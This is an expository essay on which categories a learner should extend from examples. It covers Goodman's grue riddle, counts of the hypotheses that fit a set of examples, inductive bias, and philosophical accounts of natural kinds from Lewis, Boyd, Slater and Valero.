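# Natural categories: which concepts a learner should extend from examples

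## The problem: many categories fit the same examples

A category is a rule that sorts things into members and non-members, including things that nobody has seen yet. People and machines learn most of their categories from examples. A child who has heard a few dozen animals called "dog" applies the word to new dogs. A spam filter learns from messages that users marked as junk and then sorts new mail. To extend a category (philosophers also say "project") is to apply it to new cases after learning it from examples. The literature on natural categories, which runs from Greek philosophy to machine learning, is about why some categories extend well while others fit every example so far and then fail on the next.

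The oldest image of this problem comes from butchery. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (in Fowler's 1914 translation), Socrates looks back over two speeches about love and praises two procedures in them: bringing scattered things together into one class, and then dividing the class again "where the natural joints are", without breaking any part "after the manner of a bad carver". Both speeches start from madness as a single thing. One follows its left-hand side to a kind of love that deserves blame, and the other follows its right-hand side to a divine love. Both kinds are called "love", so no one could have found the division from the word alone. Philosophers still use the image. *Plato's joints* (2008), a talk on natural kinds, lists the sorts of division they have in mind, from electrons and biological species to psychological kinds such as fear.

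Plato compared dividing things into kinds to carving an animal at its joints. A carver has the whole animal in front of him and can feel when he has missed a joint. Someone who learns a category from examples sees only a few cases, each labelled "in" or "out", and must decide how to classify the rest. Many categories fit the same labelled examples but classify the unseen cases differently, so the problem is which of them the learner should extend.

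### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this question its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He observed that some generalisations gain support from their instances and others don't. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason to expect the next piece to conduct it too, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to expect the same of the man beside him. Goodman wanted to know what makes a category projectible, that is, what makes its observed members good evidence about its unobserved members.

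The difference can't lie in the form of the inference ("the As so far are B, so all As are B"), because the inferences about copper and the third sons share that form. Goodman made this point much harder to evade by inventing two colour words that depend on some future moment t. An object is *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. It is *bleen* if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green.

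| | Someone examines it before t | Nobody examines it before t |
|---|---|---|
| **It is green** | grue | bleen |
| **It is blue** | bleen | grue |

Every emerald examined so far is green and, since t has not arrived, also grue. The examined emeralds therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses differ about emeralds dug up after t, which are green on the first and blue on the second. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, points out that if instances always support the generalisation they fit, we reach the absurd conclusion that our long experience of green emeralds is evidence that later ones will be blue.

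A stone doesn't have to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that someone examined last year is grue, and it stays both green and grue for ever. The looser wording in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), "green before time t or blue after time t", makes this easy to miss. Goodman's question also differs from David Hume's older doubt about whether the past is any guide to the future. As Scorzato (2025) explains in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Goodman accepts that nobody can justify the leap from past to future. He asks why people regard "all emeralds are green" as a legitimate conjecture and "all emeralds are grue" as a silly one when the data are the same.

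Most people at first think grue is a cheat, because its definition mentions a date and the definition of green doesn't. This suggests banning definitions that depend on time.

Goodman's reply kept grue in the literature. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to learn "green" from a dictionary. It would define an object as green if it is grue and someone examines it before t, or if it is bleen and nobody examines it before t. This definition is correct, since the table above shows that green things are grue in the left-hand column and bleen in the right-hand one. For these people, the definition of green mentions a date, so the ban would exclude green and keep grue. The ban excludes grue rather than green only if one has already decided that green is the basic word, which was the point in dispute.

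The symmetry is exact. Suppose every stone is either green or blue. Then a stone is grue exactly when the questions "is it green?" and "does someone examine it before t?" have the same answer. It follows that a stone is green exactly when "is it grue?" and "does someone examine it before t?" have the same answer, so each word can be defined from the other in the same way. Norton points out that for any notion of "the same" built from green and blue, a speaker of the other language can build a matching notion from grue and bleen. So it doesn't help to object that two green emeralds on either side of t are alike while two grue ones are not. Scorzato notes that one can always devise a language in which a given theory is simple, so an appeal to simplicity runs into similar trouble.

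Better replies draw on facts beyond the definitions. The British philosopher Richard Swinburne observed that a person can tell whether a stone is green without knowing the date, but needs the date to tell whether it is grue. This difference is real, but it concerns how observers test for a colour, which a list of emeralds doesn't record. Goodman's own answer, which he called entrenchment, relied on people's past success in making predictions with the word "green".

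Norton's reply is the most thorough. He thinks the symmetry holds only in contrived cases. An emerald's colour depends on its chemistry and on the wavelengths of light it reflects, and these give reasons to expect green after t. A defender of grue can restore the symmetry by redefining the chemistry and the wavelengths in the same way, but must then keep going until all of science is in grue-like terms. Norton argues that the ordinary and grue-like descriptions would then probably be two notations for the same facts. In Newton's theory, for example, adding a constant to the gravitational potential everywhere changes the formula but not the motions. If some difference between the green world and the grue world remained, nobody could express it, and nobody should expect a theory of induction to detect it.

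This seems right about emeralds as geologists know them. But Norton breaks the tie with facts about chemistry and light, which come from outside the examples of green stones. He says the riddle mainly undermines the rule "some As are B, so all As are B" when B can be anything. A learner with only labelled examples has no other rule to use. Scorzato, who proposes his own solution, reports that no solution has gained wide acceptance in seventy years.

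### Counting the categories

Grue is only one of an enormous number of categories that fit the same examples as green.

If objects differ only in ten yes/no attributes, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible objects. A category puts each object in or out, so there are 2^1024 possible categories, a number with 309 digits. Suppose a teacher correctly labels 50 different objects. A category fits these examples if it matches all 50 labels. It can still include or exclude each of the other 974 objects, so 2^974 categories fit.

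For any object the teacher has not labelled, each fitting category that includes it can be paired with exactly one that excludes it and is otherwise identical. Exactly half of the fitting categories, 2^973, therefore include the object, so the learner can't classify it by checking whether most of them do. More examples don't solve this, because even after 1,023 labels two categories still fit, and they differ on the one object left.

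Green and grue are both among these categories. Suppose two of the ten attributes are "green" and "someone examines it before t", and every object that isn't green counts as blue. Green and grue then agree on all 512 objects that someone examines before t and differ on the other 512. The number of categories doesn't depend on choosing sensible attributes. A list with "grue" in place of "green" would describe the same 1,024 objects and yield the same 2^1024 categories, and with either list, examples alone never determine whether a new object belongs to the category.

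### What one case can reveal about another

We can use information theory to measure how much the examples contribute. Its basic quantity is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about an outcome, measured in bits. If the outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to predict.

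*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Suppose a bag holds two coins that look alike. One lands heads nine times in ten, the other tails nine times in ten. Someone draws a coin blind and tosses it twice. Each toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. But the two tosses match 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so after one head, the chance of a second is 82 per cent. The entropy of the pair is about 1.68 bits, compared with 2 for two unrelated tosses, and the mutual information is the difference, about 0.32 bits.

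Which coin came out of the bag is a *latent variable*, a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. The two tosses are related only because both depend on which coin it was, so someone who knew the coin would learn nothing about the second toss from the first. A category can also be a latent variable. Nobody directly observes that an animal is a bird, but if being a bird explains why feathers, beaks and eggs occur together, then seeing a beak is evidence that the animal lays eggs.

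If the learner with ten attributes regards all 2^1024 categories as equally probable, its uncertainty is 1,024 bits, the same as for 1,024 separate fair coins, one per object. Each label removes only the bit for its own object, so the 50 labels give no information about the label of any other object. For one object's label to give information about another's, the learner has to treat some categories as more probable than others before it sees the examples, much as the person with the bag already knows what sort of coins are in it.

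### Candidate set and inductive bias

A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one category over another that fits the same data equally well. *From Priors to Predictions* (2025), a paper on human reasoning and neural networks, describes it as a set of assumptions, other than the data, that restricts what the learner can learn. "Bias" is a neutral term here. Engineers built convolutional neural networks, a design common in image recognition, with a bias towards treating a pattern as the same wherever it appears in the picture, because this helps.

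The crudest kind of bias excludes most categories altogether. A learner's *candidate set* is the set of categories it considers possible before it sees the labelled examples. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) adapts a small example from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, in which the learner must learn which days are good for tennis. A day has a sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), a temperature (warm or cold), a humidity (normal or high) and a wind (strong or weak). That makes 24 possible days and 2^24 = 16,777,216 categories. If the learner considers only rules that require one particular value for an attribute or leave it open, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and the wind", the candidate set shrinks to 109 categories, including the one that rejects every day.

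The learner sees three days. Two are good, both sunny, warm and humid, one with a strong wind and one with a weak wind. The third is bad, and it is rainy, cold and humid, with a strong wind. Of the 16,777,216 possible categories, 2,097,152 fit these examples. Of the 109 candidates, six fit, and each requires a sunny sky, warm air or both. The learner then has to classify a cloudy, cold day, which it has never seen. Half of the 2,097,152 categories include that day, as with any unseen day, but all six candidates exclude it. The learner therefore has a definite answer, mostly because it considers only the 109 candidates.

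The answer may be wrong. If the true rule is "any day without rain", the three labels are the same and the cloudy, cold day is a good one. But "without rain" means "sunny or cloudy", which the restricted format can't express, so this learner will be confident in a wrong answer.

The restriction reduces the number of examples a learner needs. For ten yes/no attributes, the same format allows 59,050 candidate categories. If each label rules out about half of those that remain, as Yudkowsky assumes for well-behaved cases, sixteen labels bring them down to one. Narrowing all 2^1024 possible categories to one takes 1,024 halvings, and the format accounts for about 1,008 of them before the learner sees any examples. Yudkowsky considers forty attributes, which allow more than a trillion possible objects, and concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias".

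Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the standard view that no learner can have a bias so permissive that it never does harm. On this view, every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which lead to success in some circumstances and failure in others. He adds that the exact theorems depend on how one specifies the learning problem and what counts as success, and that sufficiently weak specifications allow exceptions.

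One approach is to allow every pattern that a computer program could generate and rely on the examples to choose among them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no program can learn all of these patterns, and Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. Suppose the labels are 1s and 0s that arrive one at a time, and the learning program assigns a probability to each label before it arrives. We can build a sequence that defeats the learner by running it at each step, finding a label to which it gives a probability of one half or less, and making that the next label. A program can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is one of the patterns the learner was supposed to learn, yet the learner's predictions never settle on the correct labels. A weighted average over all computable patterns would, in theory, learn every one of them, but no program can compute that average.

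### Five answers

Something other than the examples must determine which category to extend, and the dispute is over what. One answer, in the spirit of Plato's image, is that the world has its own divisions, called natural kinds, and that the right category follows them. Another is that some properties keep occurring together because a common causal mechanism holds them together, and that a category based on such a cluster will extend to new members. Other philosophers hold that the right category depends on what people want to do with it. Another possible answer is the learner's inductive bias, which ranks the categories before the learner sees any examples. Some researchers look instead to the environment. They think the regularities and range of variation in what the learner observes provide a short list of candidates, which the labelled examples then narrow down.

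## The view that the world itself divides into kinds

The view closest to Plato's image holds that a learner should extend natural kinds. A *natural kind* is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and not only the interests of the people who use it. "Natural" describes the grouping, so its members can be artificial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* includes elements made in a laboratory among the candidates, but not "footwear under $100", which reflects a buyer's budget.

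### The chemical elements

The best evidence for the view comes from chemistry. Every atom of gold has 79 protons, and any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from. Philosophers call this number, the atomic number, an *essence*, meaning a property that every member of a kind has, that nothing else has, and that makes the members what they are.

The atomic number also explains many of an element's other properties. A neutral atom has as many electrons as protons, and the arrangement of the electrons largely determines how the atom bonds with others. A copper atom, for example, has 29 protons and therefore 29 electrons, which occupy four shells with a single electron in the outermost. In a piece of copper, these outer electrons move freely through the metal and carry electric current. Someone who tests a few pieces of copper is therefore right to conclude that all copper conducts,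 because the next piece will have the same structure, and that structure produces the conductivity. The men in the room in Goodman's example have nothing comparable in common that would make them all third sons.

The elements have sharp boundaries too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) points out that no atom lies between chlorine, which has 17 protons, and argon, which has 18, because no nucleus has 17 and a half. Finer divisions fit inside the coarser ones. Hydrogen atoms may have zero, one or two neutrons, which gives three isotopes, but all three are hydrogen.

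Even if the world divides into kinds, a thing can belong to more than one of them. Diamond and graphite are both carbon, but diamond is extremely hard and graphite is soft enough to write with, because their atoms are bonded in different arrangements. A learner who tested ten diamonds and concluded that carbon is hard would be wrong about graphite. "Carbon" and "diamond" both name real kinds, but the learner still has to find out which of them goes with hardness.

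### Words that outrun their users' knowledge

People traded gold for thousands of years before anyone had heard of protons. On an older theory of meaning, their word "gold" stood for a description, something like "heavy, yellow, malleable metal", and applied to whatever fitted it. Saul Kripke attacked this theory in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. If we discovered that gold was really blue and had only looked yellow because of an optical illusion, we would say that gold had turned out to be blue, not that there had never been any gold. Conversely, iron pyrites, or fool's gold, looks like gold but isn't.

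Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed instead that people apply a word to some samples and intend it to cover whatever has the same underlying nature, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. Putnam's example, from *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), is a distant planet whose lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Nobody in 1750 could have told the two liquids apart, but Putnam argued that the English word "water" already applied only to H₂O, so a visitor from Earth who called the other liquid "water" would have been mistaken. Kripke argued that if gold is the element with 79 protons, nothing without 79 protons could be gold, even though scientists had to discover that number.

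If this is right, a learner can learn a category without knowing the rule for it. It needs some good samples, and what those samples are made of determines what else belongs to the category.

But samples have more than one nature in common. Two gold rings have the same atomic number, but they are also both metal and both matter. "The same nature as these" picks out a category only after something has selected the right level. And sometimes the samples don't share the nature that people assumed. In the nineteenth century the mineralogist Alexis Damour found that the stones called jade were two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, but people went on calling both jade. Kripke and Putnam's account therefore needs some way of ranking the things that samples have in common.

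### Lewis on natural properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, ranks all categories. He counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous its members, so any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. He writes that properties in this sense divide reality at the joints "and everywhere else as well". Counting shared properties therefore can't show that two gold rings are more alike than a ring and a puddle. To say that, one has to treat some properties as special.

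The *perfectly natural* properties are the most special. Things that share them really resemble each other, and the causal powers of things depend on them. A description of the world that covered all of them would leave nothing out. Lewis expected physics to discover which properties these are, and his likely examples were mass, charge and the properties that distinguish quarks. He points to the discovery that neutrinos, a type of subatomic particle, are not all alike. Physicists discovered that neutrinos differ in some natural property. A philosopher who considers all properties equal has trouble saying what the discovery was, because if every class is a property, everyone already knew without an experiment that any two neutrinos differ, since some class contains one but not the other.

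Other properties are natural to a degree. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) connects them to the perfectly natural ones by chains of definitions, and the longer the chain, the less natural the property. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, someone who thinks that "charged" and "adjacent" are perfectly natural should consider "adjacent to something charged" more natural than "adjacent to an uncharged thing that is adjacent to something charged".

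This measure breaks the symmetry between green and grue because it counts only definitions that start from the perfectly natural properties, which speakers don't choose. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" can still define green from them, using a date, but that definition doesn't count. A definition of grue that starts from the perfectly natural properties has to include green, blue and a date, so it should be longer than the definition of green.

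Lewis uses the same idea in his account of the laws of nature, which he takes to be the regularities in whichever true system best combines simplicity with information. Anyone can make a system look simple by inventing a word for it. If "F" applies to all things in any world where the system holds, and to nothing else, then "everything is F" is a very short theory that implies the whole system. Lewis rules this out by requiring the theory's basic terms to stand for perfectly natural properties. Scorzato's point about simplicity is still true, but on Lewis's view most of the languages one could devise don't count when judging how simple a theory is.

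### Natural properties as meanings

Lewis also thought that natural properties are easier for words to mean. He was answering Putnam's argument that almost any consistent theory comes out true on some interpretation of its words. For example, if we pair every object in the world with another object, we can reinterpret "Nana" to name whatever is paired with the cat Nana, "cat" to apply to whatever is paired with a cat, and every other word in the same way. "Nana is a cat" is still true, and so is every other sentence that was true before. So the truth of what people say can't be the only thing that makes "cat" refer to cats.

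Lewis replied that the more natural a property is, the more eligible it is to be what a word means. The class of silver things ranks above the class of metal things, followed by green things and then grue things, which still rank far above a random assortment. The correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances eligibility against making its speakers' theories true. "Grue" does mean grue, because any other reading would fit Goodman's definition badly. Putnam objected that claims about eligibility are just more theory, which someone could reinterpret like the rest. Lewis answered that an interpretation has to assign eligible meanings, not just make the sentences about eligibility come out true.

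Lewis applied this to a puzzle of Kripke's that closely resembles the learner's problem. "Quaddition" gives the same answers as addition for small numbers but gives 5 for large ones. If someone has only added small numbers, their answers fit both functions. Lewis says that such a person means addition by default, because quaddition is less natural, with one extra "or" in its definition. Meaning quaddition would take a deliberate decision, which he suggests someone might make to tease philosophers.

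This answers the question of what someone has in mind. It doesn't explain how they came to have it in mind, and Lewis explicitly denies that he is describing a built-in human interest in natural properties. The answer also doesn't explain why a person who has green in mind should predict the next emerald better than one who has grue in mind.

### True beliefs in the wrong terms

Sider (2011), in *Writing the Book of the World*, argues that people with the wrong categories miss something even if everything they believe is true. He imagines a universe full of fluid, red on one side of a vertical plane and blue on the other. Its observers ignore this plane and divide the universe along a diagonal one, calling everything to the left "bred" and everything to the right "rue". They never misapply these words, and they make no mistakes about red and blue because they have no words for them. Sider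 finds it almost irresistible to say that they have still gone wrong, because they divide the world in the wrong place. In a later reply to critics, he adds that a description in grue-like terms can be true, and even in a sense equivalent to the physicist's, but still deficient because its structure doesn't match the world's.

In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne describe how sharply philosophers disagree about this whole way of talking. They reject the idea that good categories have a value separate from truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their argument about two pills, one of which causes many false beliefs about phone numbers and the other a single false belief about whether neutrinos have mass. They would take the first pill. But if using natural terms were valuable apart from truth, a false belief about neutrinos should be better than a false belief about a phone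 number, since it at least uses the right terms. They conclude that good words are valuable only because they help people form good beliefs.

Sider's example works for the question of which categories to extend, even on their terms. Suppose the observers take samples only from a part of the bred region that happens to be red. They invent a word for what the samples look like and conclude that all bred fluid looks that way. This is false, because the diagonal leaves some blue fluid on the bred side. The observers' beliefs were all true only while they described regions without making predictions about them.

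### What a learner can know

No one, including a child learning "dog", has a list of the perfectly natural properties, because physics is unfinished. Bas van Fraassen and others have raised a similar objection to Lewis's account of laws. They argue that scientists could reason without error, arrive at a true theory, and still be wrong about whether its basic terms stand for natural properties.

One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the mere possibility of error doesn't rule out knowledge, or we would know hardly anything. And if natural properties are easier to refer to, a science with very unnatural terms would be a strange and remote possibility. Lewis could also reply that physicists discover natural properties and laws together. They accepted the quark property called colour because they couldn't find a satisfactory system of laws without it.

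This seems a fair defence of physics, which has had centuries to revise its terms, but it is less help to a learner with fifty labelled examples. Before Damour, jade was a less natural category than turquoise, but nobody had any evidence of this, so it would have been unreasonable to generalise more cautiously from jade than from turquoise. The naturalness of a category may therefore explain why extending it worked, but a learner can't use it as a guide without some observable sign of it.

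### The definition of a chair

Everyday categories are a problem for the measure itself. Chairs come in many shapes, can be made of wood, steel, plastic or stone, and are alike mostly in how people use them. A definition of "chair" in terms of mass, charge and quarks would be enormous. Lewis accepts that the chains of definitions are long for cats, pencils and puddles, but says they would be far longer for a miscellaneous class.

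The learner also has to choose between "chair" and categories that are easy to define in physics. Suppose a child sees five chairs, each of which happens to weigh between four and five kilograms. The category of things in that weight range fits all five examples and has a very short definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ranges of mass among the possible candidates for perfect naturalness. On Lewis's measure it is far more natural than "chair", yet a child who called a watermelon of that weight a "chair" would have learned the wrong category. Lewis can explain why the English word "chair" doesn't mean this, since English speakers call heavier chairs "chairs" too. But the child has only the five examples, which fit both categories equally well.

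Sider pointed out in 1995 that many ordinary properties may have only infinitely long definitions in fundamental terms. If this is true of both green and grue, then measuring naturalness by length of definition makes them equally natural, and the measure fails on the example that made it attractive.

A defender can keep the ranking of properties by naturalness without measuring naturalness by length of definition. Many philosophers treat length only as a rough guide, and Lewis allows that degrees of naturalness could be a basic fact with no further analysis. "Chair" could then rank quite high. Lewis also suggests that a property gains some naturalness from belonging only to things with clear boundaries, such as cats, whose edges coincide with abrupt changes in density and chemical composition. Chairs have clear boundaries, but so do watermelons. And if the ranking is a basic fact, nobody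 can work out from physics where "chair" belongs in it.

### Why natural properties should be projectible

Suppose a learner could somehow see how natural every category was. It would still need a reason to extend the more natural ones.

The simplest proposal is that a category is projectible to the degree that it is natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections from Brian Weatherson. First, being electrically charged is much more natural than being green, but it doesn't take less evidence to establish that all emeralds are charged than that all emeralds are green. Second, being an electron is highly natural, but finding that a few electrons have a certain mass isn't strong evidence about the rest unless one already has reason to think that electrons form a natural category.

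Other proposals apply naturalness to whole hypotheses, or to a learner's starting probabilities. Dorr and Hawthorne suggest that reasonable starting probabilities might be a weighted average of probability functions, with more weight on the more natural ones. Such a learner would expect emeralds to be green, but it could be wrong. Lewis notes that for any ordinary world there are others that match it in everything a person has observed and are "horrendously counterinductive" everywhere else. On the usual view, the same properties are natural in all of these worlds, so a learner who relies on them does well in some and badly in others.

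Goodman didn't ask for a guarantee, so it would be unfair to demand one. But his question of why we should prefer green to grue remains, and Shamik Dasgupta's objection applies to it. He invents a rival to naturalness, "graturalness", which grue has to a higher degree than green, and asks why we should care about naturalness instead. If the answer is that natural properties make things similar, he invents "grimilarity", which gratural properties produce, and asks again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that hardly any claim about what is valuable for its own sake could survive this kind of challenge. That is a reasonable reply about value, which was Dasgupta's subject, but projectibility is about predictions that come true, and we can reasonably ask why they come true more often for some categories than for others.

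The defender's best answer is that laws of nature connect natural properties, so things that share such a property will obey the same laws and behave alike. This works very well for copper, because the structure of copper atoms gives all pieces of copper a long list of shared properties. It works much less well for things with a mass of exactly one kilogram, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as an example of things that share a natural property without forming a kind. They all respond to a given force with the same acceleration, but a bag of sugar and a brass weight have little else in common, and finding that one of them dissolves in water is no reason to expect the other to.

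## The view that natural categories are clusters held together by causes

Knowing that an animal is a tiger lets you predict far more about it than knowing only its mass. Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, lists some of the predictions: it probably hunts, it eats meat, and it can run at 65 kilometres an hour. Zoologists who see a new behaviour in one animal of a little-known species often assume, rightly, that the rest of the species behaves the same way. "Tiger" is therefore a very projectible category, but tigers have nothing that corresponds to gold's 79 protons.

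Members of a species differ from one another, and *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics* points out that evolution may change even a feature they all share today. So no internal feature, bodily or genetic, can define a species, although some features help people identify one. A tiger born without stripes, for example, is still a tiger. In *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*, Wilson, Barker and Brigandt report a near consensus among philosophers of biology that the traditional doctrine of essences is mistaken about species.

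### Boyd's property clusters

*Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd, 1991) describes a type of natural kind that doesn't need an essence, called a *homeostatic property cluster*. A property cluster is a set of properties that tend to occur together, though a member can lack some of them. "Homeostatic" comes from physiology, where it describes processes such as sweating and shivering that keep the body at a steady temperature.

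Tigers are usually striped, heavy, solitary and good at stalking, and these properties occur together far more often than they would by chance. Boyd argues that this is because causal mechanisms keep producing them together. For species that reproduce sexually, he stresses interbreeding, which spreads genes between populations and so keeps the populations from diverging. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, quotes a longer list of mechanisms from Boyd's later work, including shared pressures of natural selection and limits on how organisms can develop. The same mechanisms act on tigers that nobody has seen, so someone who sees a few of the properties in a new animal has reason to expect the others.

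This works even if no property occurs in every member. Suppose a species makes up 1 per cent of the animals in a forest, and each of five properties occurs in 90 per cent of its members and 5 per cent of other animals, independently within each group. A definition that required all five properties would exclude 41 per cent of the members (1 − 0.9⁵). But each property is 18 times as common among members as among other animals, so three of them together raise the odds that an animal belongs to the species from 1 to 99 to about 59 to 1. An observer who sees those three should raise the chance that the animal has the fifth property from 6 per cent to 89 per cent.

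The philosopher Ian Hacking objected that in loose categories like this, people, not nature, decide which properties belong together. Boyd replied that the link between the properties of a species is "causal rather than conceptual". Biologists have to find out which properties and mechanisms count towards membership, and how much.

The boundary between two clusters can also be blurred, unlike the boundary between chlorine and argon. One species gives rise to another through intermediate populations, and there may be no right answer about which species these populations belong to. Boyd thinks that drawing a sharp line through them would make the classification worse, because it would hide the variation that evolution depends on.

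### Fitting categories to causes

Boyd's general conclusion, which he calls the *accommodation thesis*, is that categories are useful for prediction and explanation only if people fit them to the causal structure of the world. He supports it with a problem in the work of the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Locke thought that a substance's hidden structure determines its observable properties, but that people can't know this structure and so have to sort substances by observable features they choose. But if they choose these features arbitrarily, they have no reason to think that the next sample will have the same hidden structure as the last one, and so no reason even to guess that it will behave the same way.

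The same argument counts against the weight range that fitted the child's five chairs, and against many other easily defined categories. Khalidi (2024), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, gives the example of round green things. They include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which he says have nothing else in common.

Some categories can follow causes less closely. Boyd expects the definition of "gene" to contain very little convention, because biologists use the concept to predict and explain, while the definition of "fish fork" can be largely arbitrary. Legal marriage in New York combines consent, which matters to psychology, with rules about which clergy may perform the ceremony. Khalidi points out that even a conventional category can be projectible. In many societies, unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and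 rates of imprisonment. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) take the accommodation thesis to mean that kinds are partly the product of human interests in classifying things, and not entirely objective features of the world.

Boyd's account gives a learner an observable sign of a natural category, which Lewis's ranking of properties does not. Anyone who watches enough animals can notice, without knowing why, that stripes, a heavy build and stalking go together, and a statistical program can find such clusters too. But the sign can mislead, because properties may go together in the samples for a reason that doesn't hold for everything with the same name.

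### One word for two minerals

Jade is the standard example. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, while nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium. Because the two have different structures, they have different densities. Suppose a jeweller measures ten pieces of jade, gets about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre each time, and concludes that all jade has that density. If the ten pieces are jadeite, the next may be nephrite, with a density of about 3.0. Measuring another hundred pieces of jadeite wouldn't help, because they are evidence only about things with jadeite's structure.

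Yet jade is still a useful category. Valero quotes the philosopher P. D. Magnus, who points out that both minerals are fairly hard, which makes them inedible and suitable for stone tools. A toolmaker who has worked only with jadeite can safely expect the next piece of jade to be hard, even if it is nephrite. The hardness comes from a different structure in each mineral, and both probably got the name "jade" partly because people wanted stones that would take a polish. So a category can be projectible for some properties and not for others, and it can support good predictions even when no single mechanism produces the shared property.

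### Stability without a mechanism

Slater accepts much of Boyd's account but thinks it gives mechanisms too large a role. He argues that a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a category projectible.

Slater uses the thermostat in his guest room to argue that having a mechanism that maintains a category's properties isn't enough to support predictions. The thermostat keeps the temperature steady while it has power, but the wiring may be bad, so his guests can't predict tomorrow's temperature just from knowing that the room has a thermostat. Slater imagines building a robot to switch the thermostat back on whenever it fails, but then the guests would need to know how reliable the robot is. The mechanisms that maintain the properties of a liver cell likewise depend on many other mechanisms in the body, any of which can fail.

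Slater borrows a related difficulty from the philosopher Carl Craver. The liver cells of two people belong to one kind, but each person's cells have their own mechanisms, so Boyd has to say that these are mechanisms of the same kind. He then needs an account of kinds of mechanism, and if those kinds are also property clusters, he needs further mechanisms to explain them. This regress might end at parts that have essences, such as molecules. Slater allows that this could happen in some cases but sees no reason to expect it in general, because biological mechanisms vary in much the same way as the things they maintain.

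Slater's main example of a cluster without a mechanism is a pair of fruit fly species, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. They look so alike that biologists at first thought they were physically identical, but they don't interbreed, so interbreeding can't be what keeps them alike. Other philosophers point to their common ancestry and similar environments. Slater replies that common ancestry keeps them alike only because little has disturbed the traits they inherited, and a lack of disturbance isn't a mechanism. He also objects to calling reproduction the mechanism. Reproduction copies traits from parents to offspring, but it also introduces the variation that evolution works on, so he thinks it would count as the mechanism only when the traits happen to stay the same.

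Slater doesn't claim these arguments are decisive, and the fruit flies seem the weaker case. A defender of Boyd can say that reproduction is a copying mechanism that works well over short periods and less well over long ones. But that defence appeals to how reliable the mechanism is over a given period, which is what he thinks matters.

Slater proposes to define kinds by how stably their properties occur together, whatever produces that stability. He pictures a clique of five friends. Anyone who sees three of them at the mall can bet that the other two are there as well, even if the group doesn't stay long. Similarly, a protein may lose its characteristic properties when heated, but the category is still projectible if those properties usually occur together when some of them occur.

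More exactly, let φ be the whole cluster, and let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be parts of it that each contain several properties. To "have" φ is to have a good many of its properties. The cluster has *cliquish stability* if two conditions hold:

- For many of the parts, anything that has the part probably has φ.
- This would still be true if circumstances were different in any relevant way, or in several relevant ways at once.

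Slater excludes circumstances that would break the laws of nature and those that contradict the connections between the parts and the cluster. Which of the remaining circumstances are relevant depends on the field of inquiry. In an example he takes from the philosopher Marc Lange, anthropologists believe that everyone of entirely Native American descent has blood type O or A. The proposed explanation is that the small band that crossed from Siberia to Alaska happened not to carry the gene variant for type B. A slightly warmer winter some twelve thousand years ago might have changed this. But a doctor in an emergency room doesn't need to consider that winter, and the generalisation would still hold if the treatment changed.

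Many philosophers think that a stable pattern doesn't justify generalising unless something explains its stability. Christopher Peacocke imagines a roulette wheel that lands on red a hundred times in a row. Someone who has watched the first fifty spins and knows that the wheel is unbiased isn't entitled to predict red on the next spin, even though the prediction would come true. Peacocke concludes that people who generalise must be committed to some condition that explains the pattern. Peter Lipton takes the opposite side, asking why a world where essences hold properties together should be easier to know than one where the properties stay together as a brute fact.

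The disagreement is partly about two different questions: whether predictions will come true, and whether someone has good reason to make them. Predictions can come true without a mechanism, as long as the pattern continues. But having good reason to make them depends on what a person knows, and knowing the mechanism is often the best evidence that the pattern will continue. Slater accepts that discovering a mechanism can help scientists determine whether a cluster is stable.

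### Projectibility as a matter of degree

Slater's definition may still exclude some useful categories. Valero reports an example from Manolo Martínez in which three of the friends are in a tense love triangle. Seeing one of them at the mall is no evidence that another is there, but seeing two together is good evidence that the third isn't. Some genes are similar, because one gene's effect depends on which others are present. In these cases a combination of properties supports a prediction, although the properties don't form a clique.

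Valero therefore drops any requirement about essences, mechanisms or clusters. Developing a proposal by Sören Häggqvist, he equates a category's naturalness with how projectible it is. A category is more projectible if the generalisations it supports have fewer exceptions, or if it supports a greater number and variety of them. "Electron" supports only a few generalisations, all without exceptions, while "tiger" supports many more, most of which have exceptions.

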